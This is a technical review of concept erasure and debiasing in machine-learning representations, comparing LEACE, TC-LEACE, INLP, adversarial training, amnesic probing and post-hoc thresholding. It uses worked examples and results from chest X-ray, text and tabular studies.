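If a probe scores above this ceiling, the representation reveals more about gender than the label does. If the representation contained no information about gender beyond the label, no probe could use it to predict gender better than the label itself does. A score below the ceiling doesn't show whether the representation contains extra information, because a probe may rank people with the same label well and still do badly on pairs with different labels.

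Conditional leakage is the direct measure. The auditor gives the probe the true task label along with the representation and calculates the AUROC separately for people with positive and negative labels. The auditor then averages the two results, weighting each by the number of pairs in its group. An average of 0.5 again means no detected leakage, though a stronger probe could still find some.

A representation can pass every ordinary probe and still leak the concept completely by this measure. Suppose the task label and the concept are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and the representation is their "exclusive or", a single number that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. This number alone gives no information about the concept, but anyone who also knows the label can always work out the concept from it.

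Training-time debiasing produces the same pattern in practice. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained encoders to be independent of a demographic attribute, either overall or among people with the same task label. They then fitted five probes of three kinds to the resulting representations. These are the figures for the Dutch dataset, a standard tabular benchmark.

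| Training | Probe on everyone | Probe within task labels | Task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Independence overall | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Independence within labels | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.89 |

Within each task label, the second encoder leaks more than the third and slightly more than the one with no debiasing. The usual probe nevertheless makes the second look almost perfectly debiased and the third look mediocre. The second encoder's task AUROC also fell from 0.90 to 0.71, a loss of nearly half its advantage over guessing, while the third encoder's barely fell.

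The usual probe's score also depends on who is in the test data. Parikh and colleagues prove that independence within labels still holds when the positive label becomes more or less common in a group, as long as the people within each label and group otherwise stay the same. Overall independence doesn't, so an unchanged model could pass a probe test at one hospital and fail it at another where a larger share of women have the disease.

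### Why an eraser can't pass both tests

He and colleagues prove that a representation cannot be linearly guarded both overall and within each label when the label and the concept are associated and the representation keeps a linear signal about the task. This is the linear counterpart of the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds.

Suppose a linear score is 1 for everyone with the positive label and 0 for everyone else, so it contains no information about gender beyond the label. If 60% of men and 30% of women have the positive label, men average 0.6 and women 0.3. Linear guardedness requires these averages to be equal. An eraser can equalize them by lowering every man's score by 0.3, but men then score 0.3 lower than women with the same label, so the score now contains information about gender beyond the label.

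The general proof follows the same steps. If a linear score's average depends only on the label, say g₁ for positives and g₀ for negatives, then the averages of the two groups differ by

β · (g₁ − g₀).

Guardedness makes this zero, so either β is zero and the label and the concept are unrelated, or g₁ equals g₀ and the score no longer separates positives from negatives on average.

A second identity shows where the leftover information sits. The covariance between a representation and the concept is the sum of three terms:

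(1 − q)·c₀ + q·c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

Here q is the share of people with the positive label. For people with the negative and positive labels respectively, the vectors c₀ and c₁ are the covariances between the representation and the concept, ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the shares who have the concept, and μ₀ and μ₁ are the average representations. LEACE sets the sum to zero. If the last term isn't zero, c₀ and c₁ can't both be zero, so some linear leakage must remain within at least one label.

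Changing the eraser doesn't help while the target stays the same. SPLINCE preserves the covariance with the task label, which leaves the last term above unchanged, so leakage within labels must remain. A nonlinear version of the theorem applies to a perfect nonlinear eraser. If the eraser's output is fully independent of the concept, any score that carries information about an associated label must depend on the concept within labels. Leakage can also remain when the label and the concept are unrelated, because LEACE deletes one direction for a concept with two values, and the concept may show up in different directions among positives and negatives.

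### Chest tubes in X-rays

He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The concept was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain the air, so a visible tube shows that the patient has already been treated. Pneumothorax appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, which makes β about 0.77 and the imputation ceiling 0.886.

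They encoded the images with RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays, and split the data by patient so that the eraser, the attackers and the final test all used different people. The attackers were a logistic regression and a neural network. The results below are from whichever did better on validation data, unless the table names one. The last column shows results for TC-LEACE, an alternative eraser described below.

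| AUROC | Before erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the representation alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Diagnosis, linear head | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Diagnosis, neural network head | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the representation passed both of the usual audits. A linear probe tested on the eraser's own data scored exactly 0.5, and the attack from the representation alone reached 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the attacker could still tell who had a tube, with an AUROC of 0.771. To see what noise alone could produce, He and colleagues shuffled the tube labels within each diagnosis in the attacker's training data and repeated the attack 20 times. The resulting threshold was 0.578,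 far below 0.771.

The linear head paid a high price for this partial protection. About 73% of its loss came from comparisons between patients who differed in tube status. Before erasure, it ranked a pneumothorax with a tube above a healthy lung without one about 95% of the time. Afterwards it did so only 61% of the time, while for a pneumothorax without a tube the figure fell much less, from 89% to 81%. By forcing the average scores of patients with and without tubes to match, LEACE had pushed down the scores of treated patients, most of whom really did have a pneumothorax. ("Healthy" here means only that the image shows neither a pneumothorax nor a tube.)

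A hospital can estimate this cost before erasing anything. Suppose the score is normally distributed with equal spread in all four combinations of diagnosis and tube, and ranks patients with the same tube status correctly with probability a. For a positive with the concept against a negative without it, LEACE should lower the AUROC to

Φ((1 − β) · Φ⁻¹(a)).

With a = 0.89 and β = 0.77, this gives 0.61. The full prediction of the loss from comparisons between X-rays with and without a tube was 0.146, slightly above the actual 0.128, because guardedness held only approximately for new patients.

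Another published method for medical images did worse than LEACE. It subtracts the average difference associated with having a tube from each image's representation, which requires knowing whether the patient has one. Within each diagnosis, this raised the neural network attacker's AUROC from 0.877 with no protection to 0.944. Much of the average difference between patients with and without tubes comes from the diagnosis, so subtracting it moves patients with tubes away from patients without tubes who have the same diagnosis.

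### Erasing within each label

He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which uses the same formula as LEACE but deletes the directions that covary with the concept among positives and among negatives, up to two in all. It leaves alone the covariance that arises because the diagnosis and the concept are associated. Fitting it requires the diagnosis and the concept label for each example, but the resulting single linear map can be applied to any new image without its diagnosis.

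On the X-rays, TC-LEACE cut the linear head's loss by 76%, from 0.176 to 0.042, with almost the same leakage within diagnoses as LEACE. It would look like the worse eraser on an ordinary probe, because the score of the attack that uses only the representation rose from 0.804 to 0.857. Most of that increase comes from information that anyone could infer from the diagnosis.

The protection is still weak in absolute terms, because a neural network can recover information that a linear eraser leaves behind. The evidence also comes from one pair of labels, and each test group contained only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax. With two other encoders, TC-LEACE leaked slightly more than LEACE within diagnoses, by 0.025 and 0.023.

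He and colleagues tested how general the result is on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They fixed 100 pairs of attributes in advance, with one attribute as the task and the other as the concept, and 85 pairs had enough images in every combination. After LEACE, a neural network or logistic regression given the task label recovered the concept among images with the same task label with an average AUROC of 0.860 to 0.900, depending on the encoder. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the original conditional leakage in place.

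The gap between the ordinary and the conditional probe averaged about 0.003, much smaller than on the X-rays, and it grew with the strength of the association. For most of these pairs, an auditor would have reached the same conclusion with either probe.

TC-LEACE also failed one of the tests set before the experiment, which was whether it would reduce the linear head's loss on comparisons across concept values, averaged over all 85 pairs. The average loss fell from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007, but after correction for running twelve tests, the p-values for the four encoders ranged from 0.056 to 0.109, above the 0.05 limit. The companion hypothesis, that leakage within labels would not rise noticeably, held.

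TC-LEACE removed about two-thirds of the loss in the third of pairs with the strongest associations, made almost no difference in the middle third, and was slightly worse than LEACE in the weakest third. It probably did worse there because it can delete two directions where LEACE deletes one. These breakdowns are descriptive and weren't part of the formal test, but they are consistent with the theorem, which predicts a conflict only when the task and the concept are associated. The choice of eraser should therefore depend on β, which anyone with both labels can compute in advance.

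### Whether the head uses what the probe finds

Even a perfect measurement of conditional leakage in a representation doesn't show how a head uses that representation. In the X-ray experiment, He and colleagues applied LEACE, fitted two heads to the same representations to predict pneumothorax, and then checked how well each head's score predicted the tube. The linear head's score predicted the tube with an AUROC of 0.569, and the neural network's score did so with an AUROC of 0.880. The probe results are identical for the two heads because both take the same vectors as input.

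The score of 0.880 also does not show that the neural network uses the tube. A head that used only the correct diagnosis would score 0.886. The network might have reached 0.880 by recognising trapped air, by detecting tubes, or by doing both, and this measurement would hardly distinguish between these possibilities. Parikh and colleagues similarly argue that a probe's ability to recover a patient's demographic group does not by itself explain why a model performs worse for that group.

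The features a probe uses don't show which features the head uses, either. Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe may rely partly on task features even when the concept's features would be enough for perfect accuracy. To find out whether the head uses information about the tube, a researcher has to change that information, in the image or in the representation, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

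## How can a classifier keep using a concept when probe and task accuracy look right?

Accuracy depends only on which side of a decision boundary each case falls. Two classifiers can therefore give the same answer to every test case while using different features. Training often favours a wide margin between the boundary and the nearest training points. Kumar and colleagues proved that this can undermine both removing a concept after training and debiasing during training. A probe trained to find gender may partly rely on profession, so INLP deletes the wrong direction. An encoder trained to hide gender may keep some information about it, because that information widens the margin for predicting profession.

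### Why a gender probe picks up profession

Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, one that depends only on gender and one that depends only on profession. A gender probe learns from four people:

| Person | Gender number | Profession number |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 2 |
| Female surgeon | 4 | −2 |
| Male surgeon | −1 | −2 |
| Male nurse | −4 | 2 |

The gender number is positive for both women and negative for both men, so a probe that uses it alone classifies all four people correctly. Its margin is 1, because the female nurse and the male surgeon are each 1 unit from the boundary. A probe that computes 0.8 × gender + 0.6 × profession is also correct for all four, and it puts each of them 2 units from the boundary. Training for the widest margin selects this mixed probe, even though profession is unrelated to gender in this sample and adds nothing to the probe's accuracy.

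Kumar and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that the representation is fixed and centred on zero, that the concept and the task have separate features, and that a linear probe can predict the concept with 100% accuracy from the concept's own features. The best probe that uses only those features has a few points nearest its boundary. If the task features alone can separate these points by concept, the maximum-margin probe will use the task features too. Here the nearest points are the female nurse and the male surgeon, whose profession numbers are 2 and −2.

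The proof tilts the clean probe slightly towards the task features. Suppose one of the nearest points is at distance m from the boundary, and the task features alone would put it at distance s on the correct side. Tilting the probe by a small angle θ changes the point's distance to

m·cos θ + s·sin θ ≈ m − mθ²/2 + sθ.

When θ is small, the gain sθ is larger than the loss mθ²/2. Points farther away may move closer to the boundary, but a small enough tilt keeps them farther from it than the nearest points. Some tilted probe therefore always has a wider margin than the clean one. If the concept has only one feature, the converse also holds, so the maximum-margin probe is clean when the task features can't separate the nearest points.

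Probes trained with cross-entropy approach the maximum-margin solution if the classes are perfectly separable and training runs long enough. In practice, training stops sooner and few concepts are perfectly separable. This rarely makes a gender probe rely less on other features, such as profession, because using them may improve accuracy when the gender features misclassify some people.

### How a projection can make a fair classifier unfair

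INLP deletes the direction its probe uses. Suppose a frozen head predicts "nurse" when the profession number is positive and "surgeon" when it is negative, so it does not use gender. The table shows one round of INLP, with the mixed probe above, on two new people, both nurses. Each pair gives gender first and profession second.

| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Before | (1, 0.5) | (−1, 0.5) |
| Probe's score | 1.1 | −0.5 |
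| Part removed: score × (0.8, 0.6) | (0.88, 0.66) | (−0.4, −0.3) |
| After | (0.12, −0.16) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Frozen head's answer | Surgeon | Nurse |

The two people had the same profession number, but they now get opposite answers. The projection has replaced the profession number with 0.64 × profession − 0.48 × gender, so a head that never used gender now depends on it. If the probe had used only the gender number, the projection would not have changed the profession numbers.

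Later rounds can't repair this, because no projection can restore information that an earlier one discarded. In the example, the four training people still differ by gender on average after the first round, so INLP would run a second round and delete the only dimension left. Kumar and colleagues prove that the vectors generally shrink with every round in which the probe finds a new direction, so enough rounds can destroy all the task information.

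### How an encoder can satisfy an adversary and keep the concept

For adversarial training, Kumar and colleagues analyse a fixed encoder followed by a trainable linear layer, whose output feeds both the task head and the adversary, a probe that predicts the concept. Suppose the training data contain four points, written as (task, concept): (1, 1), (−1, −1), (3, −1) and (−3, 1). The sign of the first number gives the task label, and the sign of the second gives the concept label. The layer takes a weighted sum of the two numbers, with the weights scaled to unit length, and the head predicts the task label from the sign of the sum. The probe uses a cut-off, predicting one concept value above it and the other below.

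| Layer's output | Task accuracy | Best probe accuracy | Margin | Output for (1, 1) if the concept changes to −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 100% | 3 of 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Task + 0.5 × concept | 100% | 3 of 4 | 1.34 | 1.34 → 0.45 |
| Task + concept | 100% | 2 of 4 | 1.41 | 1.41 → 0.00 |

Adding half the concept doesn't change the order of the four outputs, so probe accuracy stays the same at every cut-off. Only the margin changes, and it is larger for the layer that uses the concept.

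The last row shows a worse case, which goes beyond the theorem. This layer depends on the concept as much as on the task, yet it has perfect task accuracy, a probe at chance and the widest margin. Its output is 1.41 for both positive cases and −1.41 for both negative ones, so no probe could recover the concept from it, even one given the task label. The layer treats a task value of 1 in one group like a task value of 3 in the other, which is what Petersen and colleagues object to in strict matching. The dependence appears only when the concept changes while the task value stays fixed.

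Kumar and colleagues prove that a layer that uses the concept can have a wider task margin than the clean layer without changing the adversary's accuracy. Such a layer exists whenever the concept features can separate the points nearest the clean task boundary by task label. Both layers classify every training case correctly, so their outputs have the same sign on each case, and an adversary that predicts the concept from that sign is equally accurate on both.

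Under stronger assumptions, the combined adversarial loss is also lower for the layer that uses the concept. The task label and the concept must match among the points nearest the clean task boundary, and the concept features must help the task at those points more than they help the adversary at the points nearest its own boundary. Training would then move away from the clean solution even if it started there.

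### What INLP did to clean classifiers

Real networks don't meet these assumptions exactly, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments on three real datasets and one synthetic one.

| Dataset | Task | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words such as "nobody" and "never" |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does a tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is a tweet positive or negative? | Dialect |
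| Synthetic-Text | Does a text contain a number word? | Length of the text |

They used 10,000 examples from each real dataset and 1,000 synthetic texts, and kept a fifth of each for testing. They also varied how often the task label and the concept matched, from 50% of examples (no correlation) towards 100%. For the real datasets, they mainly used RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, as the encoder, and BERT gave similar results.

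The INLP experiments started with classifiers that did not use the concept, because they were trained only on examples with one concept value: sentences without negation words, tweets by women, or tweets in Standard American English. INLP was then applied to the representations while the classifier heads stayed frozen. A good removal method should leave such a classifier almost unchanged.

With INLP, accuracy on the synthetic texts eventually fell to 50%, no better than guessing, however closely the label and the concept matched. It fell sooner when they matched more closely. On the real datasets, whenever the label and the concept were related, accuracy fell to about 50% on MultiNLI and below 60% on both sets of tweets. The vectors also shrank, though not to zero. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the encoders contained other features, unrelated to the concept, that INLP did not target.

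When the label and the concept were unrelated, a probe on the real datasets started at about 50% accuracy, so the clean representations contained little or no trace of the concept. As the label and the concept matched more often, the probe's accuracy rose because it was predicting the concept from task features. INLP then deleted those features. With a test for conditional leakage, the developer could have found that there was almost nothing to remove.

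Stopping when accuracy first drops can avoid the collapse but leave a model more biased than the original. For the synthetic texts, Kumar and colleagues added or removed the padding words and measured how much the predicted probability changed. At an 80% match, when accuracy first dropped, changing the length moved the prediction by about 25 percentage points, whereas the original classifier had ignored length.

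In another set of runs, they fitted a new head after every projection, as developers often do. Accuracy fell less, but still dropped by more than 20% on MultiNLI, Twitter-AAE and the synthetic texts when the match exceeded 80%. Refitting the head also reduced the classifier's reliance on the concept, but on the synthetic texts at an 80% match, changing the length still moved the prediction by about 10 points when accuracy first dropped.

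Kumar and colleagues recommend this experiment as a general check on erasers. The eraser is applied to a classifier that doesn't use the concept, and the resulting classifier is tested to see whether it does. An eraser that fails can't be trusted to improve a biased classifier, where nobody knows the correct result in advance. Passing is weaker evidence, because an eraser that does nothing also passes.

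### The spuriousness score

Few real datasets allow researchers to change the concept as easily as the length of a synthetic text. Kumar and colleagues therefore propose a score based on the minority cases, in which the usual link between label and concept is broken. If most nurses in a dataset are women and most surgeons are men, the minority cases are male nurses and female surgeons. The score is

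| 1 − (classifier's minority accuracy) / (clean classifier's minority accuracy) |,

where the outer bars mean that the sign doesn't matter. If a classifier is right about 60% of the minority cases and a clean one about 80%, the score is |1 − 0.60/0.80| = 0.25. A classifier that relies on gender will tend to call male nurses surgeons, which raises its score.

But minority accuracy can fall for other reasons, as these invented classifiers show:

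| Classifier | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean comparator | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Relies on gender | 95% | 60% | 0.25 |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 0.375 |
| Better at the task, ignores gender | 90% | 90% | 0.125 |

Random guessing gets the worst score although it doesn't use gender. An eraser that destroys the representation can therefore look more biased than one that leaves some reliance on gender. Reporting majority accuracy as well helps to distinguish reliance on gender, which usually raises it, from general damage, which lowers it. A score of zero doesn't prove invariance either, because better task features can offset the errors that gender causes.

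The score also requires concept labels and a clean comparator. A comparator trained only on women's biographies has fewer training examples and none about men, so it may do badly on male nurses for reasons unrelated to bias. A weak comparator makes the tested classifier look cleaner than it is. The comparator may also not be fully clean, since tweets with the same dialect label can still differ in how strongly they show the dialect.

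Kumar and colleagues compared the score with the direct test on the synthetic texts. Across adversarially trained classifiers, the two had a correlation of 0.83 when 10% of the labels were randomly flipped and 0.95 when 30% were. These correlations are encouraging, but judging by the reported p-values, each is based on only about six data points. The comparison also doesn't cover classifiers damaged by INLP, for which the score is hardest to interpret.

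The same formula works for probes if the label and the concept swap roles. In the early rounds of INLP on the synthetic texts, the probes' scores rose almost to 1. They misclassified nearly every minority case because they were predicting the concept almost entirely from the task features.

### Adversarial training in the same experiments

Kumar and colleagues trained the encoder, head and adversary together, tried adversary strengths from 0.00001 to 2, and reported the strength that removed the concept best. On MultiNLI, adversarial training lowered the spuriousness score at every degree of match, but the score stayed well above zero. Adversarial training made no significant difference on either set of tweets.

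On MultiNLI, the adversary's accuracy fell only to about the share of examples in which the label and the concept matched, which is the accuracy it would get by guessing the concept from the task label. A representation that still contained a weakened form of the concept could produce the same accuracy, so this measure did little to show whether the concept remained.

In some runs, adversarial training seemed to add reliance on the concept. On the synthetic texts with no label noise, classifiers from ordinary and adversarial training both scored zero for this reliance. With 10% or 30% of the labels flipped, only the adversarially trained classifiers scored above zero. Stronger dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, reduced their reliance on the concept.

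Kumar and colleagues also started adversarial training from classifiers first trained on data where the label and the concept were unrelated. On both MultiNLI and the synthetic texts, reliance on the concept rose once adversarial training began. For MultiNLI, the adversary may not have caused the rise, because the new training data linked the label to the concept, and ordinary training on such data produced even higher reliance scores. The adversary may have slowed the rise without preventing it. The synthetic texts are stronger evidence that the adversary increased reliance, because ordinary training on them added none.

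### Do erasers that train no probe escape?

Kumar and colleagues conjecture that other probe-based methods will fail in similar ways. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* distinguishes these predictive erasers, such as INLP and R-LACE, from covariance-based ones, such as LEACE and SPLINCE. Covariance-based erasers don't train a probe, so the points nearest a probe's decision boundary have no special influence on them.

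This solves the problem in the example with four people. The women's average is (2.5, 0) and the men's is (−2.5, 0), so the averages differ only in gender. Mean Projection, LEACE and SPLINCE move points parallel to the line between the averages, which leaves every profession number unchanged. The frozen head still predicts "nurse" for both of the new people.

The problem returns when gender and profession are correlated. Suppose the gender number is always 1 for women and −1 for men, and the profession number is 1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons. If 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, the averages are (1, 0.6) for women and (−1, −0.6) for men, so the line between them now has a profession component. The table shows the output of a frozen head that uses only the profession number for the same two new people, (1, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5).

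| Eraser | Woman's score | Man's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| INLP, one round | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| INLP, until the probe is at chance | 0 | 0 |
| Mean Projection | −0.07 | 0.81 |
| LEACE | −0.10 | 1.10 |
| SPLINCE | −0.16 | 1.72 |

All three covariance-based erasers turn a classifier that ignored gender into one that gives two nurses opposite answers because of their gender. In each case, the new score is proportional to profession − 0.6 × gender. Subtracting the gender term makes the group averages equal. A new head wouldn't help, because each eraser leaves only this combination of profession and gender.

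INLP's first probe is clean here because profession doesn't separate the nearest points by gender, so one round gives the ideal result. But profession is correlated with gender in this data and still predicts it with 80% accuracy. If the developer follows the usual stopping rule, which requires chance accuracy, INLP must run another round, and that round deletes profession as well.

Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, and the damage is often milder. In the biography experiment by Belrose and colleagues, LEACE lowered the frozen profession classifier's accuracy by only 2 points. But LEACE and spectral attribute removal delete more of the task information as the correlation between concept and task grows, and SPLINCE outperformed them on the biographies when that correlation was strong. Holstege and colleagues found the same pattern in detecting toxic comments, with the comment's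 language as the concept.

Their experiments on Llama language models kept the original head. The researchers gave the models prompts that mentioned people by profession, such as "the plumber wanted that", and measured how strongly they favoured "he" over "she" as the next word. Each profession had a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber", and a factual score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". The researchers wanted to remove the stereotype and keep the fact. The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" are multiplied when each score rises by one unit, so a value of 1 means no effect.

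| Eraser | Stereotype, Llama 2 7B | Fact, Llama 2 7B | Stereotype, Llama 3 8B | Fact, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Spectral attribute removal | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Spectral attribute removal, LEACE and SPLINCE all removed most of the stereotype effect and slightly reversed it. The first two also weakened the factual effect, which they were meant to preserve. SPLINCE preserved more of the factual effect, but on Llama 2 it increased that effect by half compared with the original model. Preserving the covariance with the task therefore doesn't guarantee that a frozen model will behave as before.

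### Why a drop in accuracy doesn't prove use

Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests whether a model relies on a concept by erasing the concept from the representation and checking whether the model gets worse at its task. A drop is supposed to show that the model was using the concept. This inference fails for INLP, because the clean classifiers lost accuracy even though they had never used the concept.

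The full method includes two controls. The information control deletes the same number of random directions, which should harm performance less than deleting the concept. The selectivity control adds the true concept labels back and checks whether performance recovers. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) ran both controls on BERT in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They deleted three kinds of grammatical information and measured how accurately the model then predicted words.

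| Deleted directions | Grammatical relations | Detailed parts of speech | Broad parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| Random, as many as INLP | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean Projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| Random, as many as Mean Projection | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| Random, as many as LEACE | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

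INLP failed the information control in two of the three cases, where random deletion did even more harm. It had used 779 and 765 projections in a space of 768 dimensions, so almost no information could have survived. Mean Projection and LEACE used 41 and 45, and they passed in all three cases. After the researchers added the true labels for grammatical relations, accuracy recovered to about 97% with these two methods and to 87% with INLP.

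These controls rule out general damage, but not damage to task features that are correlated with the concept. In the nurse example, LEACE changes a clean profession score from p to p − 0.6g, where g is the gender number. Deleting a random direction from a large representation would usually do less harm, so the classifier would pass the information control. A new head given the true gender could add 0.6g back and recover p exactly, so the classifier would pass the selectivity control too. Both results would look like evidence that the original classifier used gender, even though it didn't.

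### Swapping the concept instead of deleting it

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, argue that the most serious problems are specific to deletion. They compared deletion with edits that change a concept to its opposite value. Their test used BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs in sentences like "the boy with the keys [locks or lock] the door". The edit was supposed to change the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", without changing that of the other noun, "keys".

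Canby and colleagues used separate probes to score the edits from 0 to 1 on completeness and selectivity. Completeness is how fully the edit changed or removed the subject's grammatical number, and selectivity is how little it altered the other noun's number. They trained the probes on sentences where the two numbers were unrelated, so that the probes couldn't use one to predict the other. The table gives results for BERT's final layer, with each method at its best setting.

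| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Swap, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM | Swap, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| INLP | Deletion, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| R-LACE | Deletion, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but it pushes each vector across their decision boundaries instead of projecting it onto them. With most settings, this made BERT choose the wrong verb form almost every time, which is strong evidence that BERT uses the subject's number. In the first nine layers, nonlinear swaps were more reliable than AlterRep, but no method was reliable in every layer.

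Canby and colleagues themselves suggest that the low completeness of deletion may partly reflect the measurement. Real sentences have singular or plural subjects, so the probes were never trained on vectors without grammatical number, and their answers for such vectors may be arbitrary. Canby and colleagues also object that earlier critics tested only whether a model could be retrained to use a deleted concept, not whether the existing model used it. This objection doesn't apply to the main INLP experiments by Kumar and colleagues, which kept the head frozen.

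Swapping can also confuse a concept with its correlates. AlterRep's selectivity of 0.72 means it somewhat changed the other noun's number too, and Canby and colleagues measured only that one other property. If swapping gender also shifts the features for profession, the answer of a classifier that doesn't use gender will still change. Swapping can test a model but doesn't debias it, because the edited vector still contains a value of the concept.

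## What do direct comparisons of the two families show?

When the goal is equal error rates or good accuracy in every group, an ordinary encoder with a well-fitted head or well-chosen thresholds usually does nearly as well as a network trained to be fair. The evidence is strongest for tabular data and photographs. Most comparisons on text freeze the language model for both methods, so they don't test much of what training could change.

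### What a comparison has to hold equal

| What should match | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Base model | A better encoder looks like a better debiasing method |
| Concept labels | One method learns the concept for every training example, the other for a few hundred |
| Tuning | One method gets a search for its best settings, the other runs on defaults |
| Head | The same edited vectors give different gaps with a frozen and a retrained head |
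| Selection rule | Each method stops at a different point between accuracy and fairness |
| Strictness | One method must equalise the groups exactly, the other only roughly |

The encoder can matter more than the method. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) fitted new heads on ordinary encoders for the bird photographs. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% with the usual encoder, ResNet-50, and 97.2% with a newer one, ConvNext. Group DRO, which trains the whole network to protect the worst group, reaches about 91% with ResNet-50. Testing one method on ResNet-50 and the other on ConvNext would therefore mostly compare the encoders.

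The selection rule can decide whether a method appears to help at all. Shen and colleagues choose among versions of a model by their distance from a perfect one:

√[(100 − accuracy)² + (100 − fairness)²].

When Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to the biographies, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, while fairness on this scale rose from 81.6 to 90.5. The distance was 26.5 before and 26.6 after, so the unedited model would have narrowly won under this rule. With slightly more weight on fairness, INLP would have won.

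When methods differ in how strictly they enforce fairness, the comparison usually favours training-time methods, because many of them only approximately equalise error rates. In simulations, *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) found that a training-time method gave up some fairness for accuracy when the groups had different base rates. Strict thresholding did not allow this trade-off, so part of its apparent loss of accuracy came from meeting a stricter standard.

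### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt devised a procedure called unprocessing to remove the differences in base model and strictness. In the invented example below, model A comes from ordinary training and model B from a fairness method. The gap is the largest difference between groups in true or false positive rate.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.30 |
| B | 77% | 0.10 |
| B, with thresholds chosen only for accuracy | 79% | 0.28 |
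| A, with thresholds chosen to keep the gap at 0.10 | 78% | 0.10 |

A is more accurate and B is fairer, so the first two rows aren't enough to tell which is better. The third row is the unprocessed version of B. Its accuracy, 79%, is the highest B's scores can give, and it is lower than A's. With new thresholds, A is as fair as B and one point more accurate. Changing a group's threshold doesn't change how the model ranks people within that group, so unprocessing lets us compare the scores themselves.

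The full experiment used race as the concept and went as follows for each dataset:

1. Train 1,000 models, from 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method with 50 random settings each.
2. Unprocess every model, using validation data to choose the thresholds.
3. Pick the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy, ignoring fairness.
4. Set that model's thresholds again, this time for the best accuracy with a gap of at most r. Repeat for values of r in steps of 0.01.
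5. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on test data.

At every level of r, the thresholded model matched or beat the others, within 95% confidence intervals. Fairness methods were still useful, since a model trained with one produced the most accurate scores on three of the five census tasks. Cruz and Hardt suggest that these methods may improve accuracy partly because they use more computing time.

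One of the methods, the correlation remover, is closely related to linear concept erasure. It subtracts from each input column the part that a linear model could predict from race. It produced the best scores on two of the tasks, but without thresholding it gave poor combinations of accuracy and fairness. The models that did best on these tables were nonlinear, so they could still use whatever nonlinear traces of race the remover left.

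Hardt, Price and Srebro gave a theoretical reason to expect thresholding to do well. They proved that if a score is close to the best possible one in squared error, thresholding it performs nearly as well as the best classifier with equal error rates. Other researchers have constructed exceptions, but none appeared in these datasets.

If a model predicts one group better than another, equalising the error rates exactly may require randomising some decisions for the better-predicted group. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, letting the error rates differ by up to 0.05 removed the need for randomness. Their software uses linear programming to find the best thresholds for any chosen gap, which earlier packages couldn't do.

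### Later tests of thresholding

*ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark of fairness methods, included Cruz and Hardt's tool. When the benchmark evaluated the models' scores rather than their yes-or-no decisions, the tool's performance dropped significantly, even when the permitted unfairness was as high as the untreated model's. The tool optimises decisions, so it isn't designed to produce good scores. One training-time method that does optimise scores lost no performance at any level of fairness. Good scores matter to a recruiter who wants to rank candidates, not just shortlist them.

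*ABCFair* also found that training-time methods tended to improve several fairness measures at once. Two of them, LAFTR and Prejudice Remover, achieved good combinations of performance and equal opportunity even though they can't target equal opportunity directly. Methods that alter the data before training were more efficient at improving the one measure they targeted.

*Where to Intervene?* (2026) trained models on synthetic tables that software had generated from real records, with random noise to protect the people in them. Thresholding remained reliable, while methods that act before or during training were more fragile when the synthetic data differed from the real data.

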